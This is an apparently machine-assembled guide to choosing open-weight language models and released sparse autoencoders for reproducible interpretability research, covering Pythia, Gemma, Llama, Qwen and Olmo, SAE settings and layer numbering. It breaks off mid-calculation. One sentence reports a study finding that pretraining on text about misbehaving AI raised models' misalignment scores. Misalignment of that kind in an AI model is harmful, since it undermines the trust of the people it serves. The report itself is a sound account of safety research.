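# Choosing open-weight models and released sparse autoencoders for reproducible interpretability research

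## What it takes to reproduce an interpretability result

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Much of the work is a kind of reverse engineering, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes as breaking the network into parts, proposing a role for each part and testing the proposal. For a language model, this requires access to the weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Closed models rarely provide that access. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 137 papers that used closed models and found that researchers did almost nothing with the models except prompt them. Interpretability research therefore relies mostly on open-weight models, whose weights anyone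 can download.

Many studies also require downloading a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few simpler pieces. Training a full set of SAEs for a modern model is expensive, so most researchers use sets that others have released. A published finding then depends on several files and programs that its author did not make, and another researcher must know exactly which ones were used to reproduce it. Careful records do not show whether the finding holds for other models.

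### Layers, activations and the residual stream

The models in question are transformers. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward or MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which works on each token position separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

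$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the attention output and $f_i^l$ is the MLP output. Every layer adds to what is already there, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token position. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,400 residual-stream activations, each containing 2,560 numbers.

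A researcher can read activations by recording them over many texts and looking for patterns. In patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to an activation to push the output in some direction. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching and steering to find where a model sets its output language. They took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one language direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's residual-stream vector from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. The patch had almost no effect before layer 15. At layers 15 and 16, it switched the output to English when the good run's target language was English. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, and so did steering with the average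 difference between good and bad runs. Using a vector from the same sentence began to matter only at layer 17.

### Sparse autoencoders

The obvious units to study would be single neurons, the individual entries in the model's intermediate vectors. They turn out to be poor units, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE looks for better ones. Given an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, it computes

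$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

in the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which documents Google's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results, and training pushes the sum $\hat{x}$ to be close to $x$. An SAE feature is one entry of this dictionary: a direction in activation space (the column) and the strength with which it is active (the number).

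The width $M$ of an SAE is its number of features, which is much larger than $n$. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. The SAEs that Qian and Scherrer used on Gemma 3 4B had a width of about 262,000 and an L0 of roughly 100 to 150.

What keeps the list sparse is the activation rule $\sigma$. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature, leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds the threshold and zeroes it otherwise, so the number of active features can differ from token to token. In its basic form the JumpReLU training loss is

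$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second counts active features. A larger $\lambda$ makes the SAE sparser but less accurate. No single setting is right, so a release can offer a dozen SAEs for the same layer, and "the layer 12 SAE" may not identify a specific file.

The reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to capture. It limits every claim about features, because a signal in the error will not show up in any feature. Qian and Scherrer measured fidelity as $1 - \lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert / \lVert x\rVert$ and got 0.90 to 0.96 for the Gemma 3 SAEs at the token position they studied, so the error was at most a tenth as long as the activation. For a set of SAEs on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, fidelity was 0.26 to 0.55. At that level they could not run one of their feature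 tests, and they would have learned little from a null result.

Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active features, but it uses them to predict an MLP sublayer's output from that sublayer's input. If the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features in different layers become linear. This makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits, the pathways of features through which a model produces a particular behaviour.

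### Open weights and full openness

Most downloadable models are open-weight only, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although people often call them "open source". Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running the model but not for training it. The Open Source Initiative's formal definition of open-source AI requires the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. For researchers in this area, a fully open model needs to go slightly further, with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) all public.

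Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how pretraining was done. None of the 27 open-weight entries met the criteria for training code or replicable data, while all 14 open-source entries met both. This split is partly a result of the method, because Islam and Zaman used the same kind of availability to sort the models. More surprisingly, none of the 41 met the criterion on overlap between training and test data. Unknown overlap can badly distort a result, but a public corpus at least lets a researcher search for it.

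Open weights are enough for a causal test inside a finished model. Suppose the question is whether some direction in the residual stream matters for French. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, picked out SAE features that were far more active on one language than on nine others. They then removed the feature's direction while the model ran, replacing each activation $x$ by

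$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the two strongest features for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and affected the others far less. Nobody needed to know what the model had trained on.

Studying the effects of training data often takes more than open weights. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with varying amounts of such text, and found that adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Activations from a finished model could not have established this, because the experiment required changing the corpus. Similarly, researchers would need the data and training code to find out how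 much French a model must train on before it develops a French feature, and checkpoints to find out when in training the feature appears. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that open weights suffice for many questions about mechanisms, but that questions about the role of training data often need some combination of data, checkpoints and gradients.

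Even on their own, open weights have one large advantage over a closed model, because researchers can keep using the same file. A company can update or retire a closed model, and Miller and colleagues note that findings about a retired version can no longer be replicated.

### Three ways of repeating a finding

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data, and generalisability as the extent to which results apply in other contexts. Adapted to interpretability, reproduction means rerunning the same artefacts, replication means repeating the study with a new random seed or a new SAE, and generalisation means testing the claim on another model. Usage varies. *Improving Reproducibility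 in Machine Learning Research* (2020) treats a new analysis of the same data as a test of whether work is "robust", so retraining an SAE might count as a robustness test instead of a replication.

A hypothetical finding is that feature 1234 at layer 12 detects French. The evidence is that the feature's average activation is high on 100 French sentences and close to zero on their translations into nine other languages.

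To reproduce a result, a second researcher downloads the same model and the same SAE and runs the same code on the same sentences. Feature 1234 is then the same column of the same matrix, and the averages should match almost to the last digit. If they don't, something in the setup differs. For example, the second researcher may have numbered the layers differently. McDougall and colleagues count layers from zero, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth block.

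Attempts to reproduce interpretability research often run into mundane technical failures. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check 30 pieces of interpretability research by running their code, and found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of them. The most common problems were model loading, mismatched array shapes and the software environment. That figure needs caution because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 pieces, although human-written code broke in the same ways, and because one failed item in any of three runs was enough to count. It measures how often something breaks rather than how often the finding is false. Some failures did affect the result itself. In one case, a correlation of 0.66 in the original came out as 0.72 on rerunning because the original had used only a subset of the examples.

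Replication is harder. Suppose the second researcher trains a new SAE on the same activations with the same settings but a different seed. The number 1234 no longer identifies the same feature, because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. The researcher has to look for a feature that points in a similar direction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts two features as a match when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7 (1 would mean identical directions). The match may be feature 40,817. Finding no match would not be unusual either, since *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) showed that SAEs that differ only in their seed learn partly different features.

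If a feature has no match in a new dictionary, the original finding about the model may still hold. The model's activations carry as much information about French as before, but the new dictionary may divide it differently, for instance between two features. Existing dictionaries already do this. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, Deng and colleagues found that removing the top two French features together harmed the model's French more than the combined effects of removing each one separately. In six layers, the second of those features was also among the top two for Spanish, and a feature like that would pass a test for French that left out Spanish. So "the model represents French at layer 12" can hold up in a replication even if "feature 1234 is the French feature" does not, and an author should say which they are claiming.

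Generalisation raises a harder problem, because it is unclear what "the same" means in a different model. Each model has its own activation space, often of a different size, so directions cannot be compared directly, and layer 12 may be early in one model and late in another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five respects in which a mechanism might carry over: it might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a corresponding region of the space of weights or activations. Trott tested depth and timing on Pythia, a suite of models trained by one recipe that differ in controlled ways, here in size and random seed. Attention heads that look back at the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion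 tokens, across seeds and sizes. Their position in the network varied considerably more, even though this was an easy case, with a very simple mechanism and the same training data throughout.

Similarly, the functional claim that there are features for particular languages holds in at least two model families. Deng and colleagues found such features in Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma models, and *LangFIR* (2026) reports that removing the top two for a language in Llama 3.1 8B substantially raises prediction loss for that language only. Layer numbers generalize less well across models. Qian and Scherrer located the switch to English at layer 16 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, but it came at layer 18 of 32 in Qwen3.5 9B, an Alibaba model, and at layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. In all three models, content arrived one layer after the switch.

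Qian and Scherrer report that no feature in Llama 3.1 8B is exclusively language-specific, which appears to contradict Deng and colleagues, who used SAEs from the same release. The most likely explanation is that they measured different things. Deng and colleagues averaged over whole sentences, while Qian and Scherrer looked at the last token of a translation prompt, where reconstruction was poor. Both results can be right. The claim that a feature "detects French" is too vague to test on a second model unless it specifies the text, the token position and the measure.

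### What a result rests on

Feature 1234 and its averages depend on six things, any of which can differ between two laboratories that both believe they are running the same experiment:

- The weights: one exact checkpoint, and either the base model (pretraining only) or the chat model (trained further to follow instructions).
- The tokeniser, which determines how a French sentence splits into tokens and so which activations exist to be measured.
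- The SAE, down to its layer, its place within the layer, its width, its L0 and its training seed.
- The library, the software that loads the model and names its hook points, the places where a researcher can read or change activations.
- Numerical precision, the number of bits per value: coarser rounding can carry an activation across a JumpReLU threshold.
- The text data, which means the sentences in the test and also the text that produced the activations on which the SAE trained.

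## Choosing the model: GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Llama and newer families

Of those six things, the weights limit what a study can find the most. The model has to show the behaviour being studied and come with whatever else the question requires, such as checkpoints for a question about training. No family offers everything, because the models with the fullest training records are mostly small and weak, and most strong models are released without their training data. It is therefore better to settle the research question before choosing a family.

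### Learning a technique, or testing it on a known circuit

GPT-2 Small is the usual place to start. OpenAI released it in 2019 as the smallest of four base models ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Anyone can download them without registering, under a permissive MIT-style licence. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, few enough that a researcher can switch off each of the 144 heads in turn.

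GPT-2 Small is now attractive mainly because researchers have already worked out so much about it. The best-known result is a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Anna", the name that has appeared only once. Some attention heads move candidate names towards the output, and others suppress the repeated one. Researchers have also traced how the model handles a numerical greater-than comparison. These results can be used to test new circuit-finding methods, and beginners can use them to check their own code.

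GPT-2 is a poor choice for questions about training. OpenAI never released the training text, and *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists one checkpoint per GPT-2 model in its comparison of the model suites of the time. Ten GPT-2 training runs by other researchers, described in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), are a partial remedy. They produced new models with 124 and 355 million parameters, with 600 checkpoints saved for each. These models have GPT-2's architecture but different weights, so a circuit found in OpenAI's model may be in different heads.

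### Questions about training and scale

Pythia is suited to comparing models of different sizes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released it in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and later added 14M and 31M versions. All are base models under the Apache 2.0 licence and can be downloaded without requesting access. Within each version of the suite, every size was trained on the same data in the same order, so a difference between the 160M and 1.4B models should not come from differences in training data or its order.

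The bookkeeping is simple enough to do by hand. One training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run has 143,000 steps:

$$1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 \times 143{,}000 = 299{,}892{,}736{,}000$$

Each Pythia training run covers about 300 billion tokens and has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. Researchers can identify exactly which text the model had seen at each checkpoint.

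The standard Pythia models did not see all of their training corpus, a collection of English text called the Pile. The corpus contains 334 billion tokens, and the models never reached about a tenth of it. EleutherAI also trained a second copy of the suite on a deduplicated Pile of 207 billion tokens. Those models start their second pass through the data at around step 99,000, so a memorisation study should treat checkpoints before and after that point differently.

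Biderman and colleagues used the Pythia suite to test whether models do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training data. The correlation appeared only after about step 65,000 in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, and was largely absent in smaller ones, so a researcher using only the 410M model would have reported a null result. To test a causal effect directly, they also retrained models on the last 7% or 21% of the data with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced measured gender bias.

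The Pythia suite is less uniform than its design suggests. Pythia Paths, a third-party audit, notes that the 6.9B and 12B models started from a different initialisation scheme, so they differ from the smaller models in more than size. Older papers may also use the first version of Pythia, in which the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models were trained with batches twice as large, and their checkpoints labelled step 1,000 came from the 500th update.

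A model's behavior can also change a lot within a thousand training steps. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed the IOI task through Pythia's training and measured how often a model ranked the correct name above the repeated one. The official 160M model started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later rose almost to 100%. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout, so the dip was not visible in the loss curve. At the low point, a set of heads was already copying the repeated name to the output, while the head that suppresses the name in the finished model gave the repeated mention less than 1% of its attention.

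The same intervention can have opposite effects at two checkpoints of the same model. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with random vectors of the same length, the model's preference for the right name improved at step 2,000 but collapsed at the end of training. If a paper reports the intervention without the checkpoint, readers can't tell whether to expect an improvement or a collapse.

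The official checkpoints show the dip, but the nearest ones are at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so the true minimum could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) therefore trained a new Pythia-160M on the deduplicated Pile and saved it every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. The minimum in that run came at step 2,850, but the official model's may fall at a different step because the new run used a different seed. According to the model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, the new model's loss differed from the official deduplicated model's by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. The new run stops at step 10,000, so it is useful only for studying early training.

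Retraining Pythia requires the Pile, which has become harder to get. Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems* recounts that one component, Books3, held roughly 191,000 copyrighted books from a pirate site, and that a Danish anti-piracy group forced it offline in July 2023. The Pile's original host later stopped offering the entire corpus. In *No longer downloadable (and solution!)*, the Hugging Face user monology posted a copy without Books3 and four other components. That copy is enough for collecting example sentences, but it lacks some of the data Pythia was trained on.

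Pythia's exact training data is still available in tokenised form. Hugging Face lists it as EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, in 30-gigabyte files, and in March 2026 the documentation for EleutherAI's *pile-preshuffled-seeds* still referred readers to it. Anyone planning a retraining study should download it early, after getting their institution's view on the copyrighted text. Old scripts may need repair, because the original Pile loader fails with version 4.0.0 or later of the "datasets" package, according to the training library Oumi. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes EleutherAI's successor corpus, which avoids the copyright problem by using 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, but the older Pythia models were not trained on it.

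Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the modern alternative to Pythia. Its models are fully open, have 7 or 32 billion parameters, and are released under Apache 2.0. The family includes base models, chat models, "Think" models that write out their reasoning first, and 7B "RL-Zero" models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Checkpoints cover every stage of training, so researchers can test whether a feature appears during pretraining or only once the model learns to follow instructions. Pythia can't be used for this test because it has no chat versions.

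Olmo 3 is much less useful for studying scale because it comes in only two sizes. Its training is also expensive to repeat. The 32B model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million, whereas two researchers could retrain the start of Pythia-160M for one paper. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about twenty times Pythia's total, so even searching the data is a large job, though a 150-billion-token sample makes smaller experiments possible. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind Olmo, has since added Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7B model that mixes attention with recurrent layers, so researchers can test whether a mechanism depends on attention.

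### How much one training run can tell

Even with every checkpoint from a single training run, researchers can't tell which parts of the model's development were due to chance. To find out, van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia 45 more times, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. Each seed determines both the initial weights and how documents are packed into batches.

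Training followed a broadly similar course across model sizes and seeds. Models of every size and nearly every seed began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, and the quality of the linguistic information in their activations levelled off around step 10,000. The performance of probes, small classifiers that read such information from activations, followed almost the same trajectory at every size.

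Individual answers were another matter. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each new seed's multiple-choice answers with the original model's using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. From about step 10,000 onward, kappa stayed near 0.5. If the models chose among four options equally often, $p_e$ would be 0.25 and a kappa of 0.5 would mean agreement on 62.5% of questions. Two runs of one recipe, with similar overall accuracy, would then differ on more than a third of the answers. A circuit study that rests on twenty prompts one model happens to get right may have nothing to explain in the next seed.

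Two of the ten runs at 410M also failed outright. Seeds 3 and 4 had sudden loss spikes and finished with unusually low accuracy. Ten runs are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, but these failures are reason enough to check the loss curve before treating any single run as typical.

The IOI dip also occurred with other seeds. Dahiya and Blondin examined nine more 160M runs from the collection, and accuracy fell below 50% in all of them, averaging 27.7% at the low point. This is much stronger evidence than the original run alone that the dip results from the training recipe.

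Another reason the 160M size is best for seed studies is that EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection includes six extra runs at that size. Three change only the data order and three change only the starting weights, so a researcher can separate the two effects. According to Pythia Paths, the repositories named pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026, while seeds 1 to 9 used the standard Pile. The published comparisons at those two sizes therefore changed the data along with the seed. Pythia Paths says that standard-Pile models now occupy the old names, but the card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* still states that no standard-Pile version exists. Citing the commit, which identifies one exact version of the files, is safest because a repository's contents can change while its name stays the same.

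### Behaviours that small models lack

The French feature in the earlier example could not come from Pythia, because EleutherAI describes the models as English-only and unsuitable for translation. A 160M base model also cannot follow instructions, refuse requests or produce long chains of reasoning, so researchers use Gemma, Llama or Qwen to study these behaviors. The developers of all three families release the weights but not the training data.

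| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Licence | Base and chat versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma Terms of Use, gated | both |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Gemma Terms of Use, gated | both |
| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B, 26B, 31B | Apache 2.0 | both |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B to 405B | Llama Community License, gated | both |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | Llama Community License, gated | chat only |
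| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 235B | Apache 2.0 | both at most sizes, no base model at 32B |
| Qwen3.5 | under 1B upward | Apache 2.0 | varies by size |

"Gated" means Hugging Face releases the files only to a logged-in user who has accepted the developer's terms. This seldom prevents access, but an automated rerun will fail without an access token from an approved account. The Gemma and Llama terms also set conditions on sharing modified copies, which matters to researchers who want to share a fine-tuned model. Newer releases have mostly dropped such terms. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* credits Chinese laboratories with setting the better standard that American companies have begun to follow.

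Advice on the best default model goes out of date quickly. In September 2025 the recommended default was Qwen3. Each Qwen3 model could run with or without written reasoning. The family had a good range of sizes, and most of its models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 were decent choices for studies that did not need reasoning. Llama 4 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, had a poor reputation among interpretability researchers. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion parameters per token but has 109 billion in total, so its weights alone take up about 218 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision.

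Stronger models have appeared since. Qwen3.5 came out on 15 February 2026 (Raschka, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026) and Gemma 4 on 31 March (Codersera, *Gemma 4 vs Qwen 3.5*, 2026). The first open-weight Qwen3.6 model followed on 16 April. That month, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) ranked Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B as the most capable open-weight models under 32 billion parameters.

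More capable models can be harder to study. Qwen3.5 comes in dense and mixture-of-experts versions, and *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers* describes both as combining attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. These layers keep a running summary of earlier tokens, whereas attention accesses each earlier token separately. A method that reads attention patterns therefore misses part of how information moves through the model. Methods that work on the residual stream are less affected. Qian and Scherrer, for example, patched Qwen3.5 9B the same way as Gemma and Llama.

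Interpretability researchers have adopted new models more slowly than labs have released them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) still used Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen3, the families for which other people had already trained transcoders. As of December 2026, these older families remain the sensible default for most new projects, and a dense Gemma 3 or Qwen3 model with 1 to 14 billion parameters is a good first candidate. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are worth the extra work when smaller or older models cannot do the task at all. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 are poor choices for studying what instruction training changes, because they have no released base model for comparison.

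### Small or capable

Interpretability researchers have long favoured small models, and some of them see this as a problem. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recorded the largest open-weight model in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40% on MMLU, a broad four-option knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. Better open-weight models existed by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that cost and engineering kept researchers from using them. Some of the scores are estimates based on similar models, and the survey is dated, since a current 4B model is far more capable than most of the models in it.

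A weak model can still be a reasonable choice. MMLU scores are little help in judging whether GPT-2 Small is suitable for studying a circuit it demonstrably has, and a small model lets a researcher run every control on every head. The risk is in assuming that the conclusion also holds for larger models. For example, earlier work on GPT-2 Small found that transcoders damage the model's predictions less than SAEs on MLP outputs at the same L0, but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Varma et al., 2024) found the reverse on Gemma 2 2B.

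Lieberum and colleagues give four possible explanations for the two studies' different results. The first is that transcoders may fail on modern models, since Gemma 2 is larger than GPT-2 and its MLP sublayers have a gating mechanism that GPT-2's lack. The others are that the JumpReLU rule may help SAEs more than transcoders, that other training details differed, and that either team may have made an error in its code. Testing the first explanation, the only one that concerns the model, would require training both kinds of dictionary on both models with the same code.

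### When to add a second family

Researchers need to test a second model family when their claim extends beyond the model they studied. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B alone can support the claim that removing a particular direction damages French in that model, but a paper claiming that language models have language-specific directions should also test at least one model from another developer.

Other members of the same suite cannot fill this role. Pythia models of different sizes and seeds share a tokeniser, an architecture and a corpus, so a quirk caused by any of these will show up in every model. A chat model and its base model are even more alike. Pythia's layers also run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, which is unusual. In GPT-2, the MLP's input includes the attention output from the same layer, so a circuit that uses this step must work differently in Pythia.

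The best second model is one that could disprove the first result. If a GPT-2 finding might depend on the old architecture, it should be retested on Gemma 2 2B or a small Qwen3 model. If it might depend on the training data, Olmo 3 is more useful than a third closed-data family, because researchers can inspect what it was trained on. Researchers should keep the measures, texts and token positions fixed across models, but match layers by function rather than by number.

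Dahiya and Blondin provide direct evidence for a mechanism in one suite, Pythia. In the 160M, 410M and 1B models, they copied the mature suppressing head into the early checkpoint and recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement that training eventually brings. They also found related reversals in two GPT-2 training runs and in OLMo, an earlier Olmo family, but they do not assume that the same circuit produces them.

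## Choosing a released sparse autoencoder, and how far to trust its features

Researchers who rely on SAE features need a model for which somebody has already trained SAEs, because few groups could train a full set themselves. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The main releases differ in ways that affect results.

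| Release | Models | Base or chat | Layers and sites | Widths | L0 | Activation rule | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs (2024) | GPT-2 Small | base | all layers; residual stream | 24k | varies by layer | ReLU | OpenWebText |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | base, some 9B chat | all layers of 2B and 9B, some of 27B; residual, attention, MLP | 16k to 1M | several per width | JumpReLU | Gemma pretraining text |
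| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | base | all layers; residual, attention, MLP | 32k, 128k | about 50 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | SlimPajama |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3 270M to 27B | both | all layers; residual, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16k and 262k; up to 1M at four layers | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU | Gemma 3 pretraining text; chat responses for chat models |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | three Qwen3 and four Qwen3.5 models | base, except Qwen3.5 27B | all layers; residual stream | 32k to 128k | 50 or 100 | TopK | Qwen's in-house pretraining text |
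| David Chanin's Gemma 4 SAEs (2026) | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B, 31B | base | one to three layers per model; residual stream | 65k, 131k | 100 for E4B | BatchTopK for E4B | the Pile for E4B |

Releases round their widths differently, so 64k and 65k both mean 65,536, and 256k and 262k both mean 262,144. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

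Gemma Scope 2 is the most complete release, while Qwen-Scope covers newer models and includes mixture-of-experts versions. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features and the texts that activate them, also hosts smaller releases for Olmo 3 7B and 32B and for Pythia-70M (Neuronpedia, 2026). These SAEs are useful for questions about training because the models are fully open.

### From the model version to one file

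The SAE should have been trained on the exact model version under study. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, atawfeek ran Chanin's base-model SAEs on the chat version of the same model. Variance explained is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. It was −1,008, −268 and −69 at the three layers, so the reconstructions were far worse than guessing the average. Training the SAEs further on about 25 million tokens of chat-model activations raised variance explained to between 0.81 and 0.87.

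McDougall and colleagues cite earlier findings that SAEs usually transfer from base to chat models. They made the Gemma Scope 2 chat SAEs by fine-tuning the base ones on the chat models' own responses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that the team trained the 2024 chat SAEs without such responses, using pretraining text formatted as user prompts.

Display names can give the wrong model. Neuronpedia's *gemma-4-e4b* (2026) is headed "Gemma-4-E2B", which is a different model, so it is better to copy the identifier than the heading. The training text also needs checking. Shaw's *gemma-loupe* (2026) offers SAEs for all 35 text layers of Gemma 4 E2B, but Shaw trained them only on English web text, so they are a poor place to look for a French feature.

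The site depends on the question. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs for finding features linked to a behaviour, and transcoders for tracing circuits. It also recommends transcoders with a skip connection, which adds a linear map of the input to the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The linear map approximates the linear part of the MLP's computation, and the features represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that adding the map improved reconstruction at a given L0.

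Researchers should choose a layer based on where the behaviour occurs, which patching can help to find. Gemma Scope 2 has its full range of settings at only four layers of each model, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. For Gemma 3 4B, these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The other layers have only two widths, 16k and 262k, and two L0 settings, small and big. Qian and Scherrer found a language switch at layer 16, so a researcher studying it must either use one of the two L0 settings available there or move to layer 17, where the content of the sentence has already begun to matter.

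Layer numbers are easy to misread. Gemma Scope 2 counts layers from zero, but the overview in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) counts from one. A GPT-2 SAE labelled "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre" reads the residual stream before layer 8, which is the output of layer 7. Official sample code can also be wrong. The sample code in the model card for the Gemma 3 4B chat SAEs, by McDougall and colleagues, loads layer 12 from the four-layer folder, but their paper does not list layer 12 among the four for that model.

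For most feature-finding work, Google DeepMind suggests a width of 262k features and a medium L0 of 30 to 60. However, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* explains that the pressure for sparsity in a wide dictionary can split a general feature into narrower ones, or let a narrow feature absorb part of its role. A feature for words starting with L might then fail to activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature is active instead. Matryoshka training reduces this problem by training smaller dictionaries, nested inside the large one, to reconstruct the activation on their own. Gemma Scope 2 and Chanin's Gemma 4 SAEs both use versions of it.

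The L0 labels are approximate. Google DeepMind's announcement defines "big" as 90 to 150, while the model card gives 60 to 150 for "large". The exact value is in the config.json file saved with each SAE. Repeating the main measurement at a neighbouring width or L0 is a quick check of whether a result depends on these settings.

A full path leaves little doubt about which transcoder is meant. For example, Neuronpedia (2026) lists a path that starts with the repository for the Gemma 3 4B chat model, continues with the folder of transcoders for every layer, and ends in "layer_26_width_262k_l0_small_affine". The ending gives the layer, width and L0 setting, and "affine" means the transcoder has a skip connection.

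### Memory

An SAE can take up more memory than the model it explains. Qwen3-8B has residual-stream vectors of 4,096 numbers, and its Qwen-Scope SAEs have 65,536 features. Each SAE has an encoder and a decoder matrix of that size, so one layer needs

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 65{,}536 = 536{,}870{,}912$$

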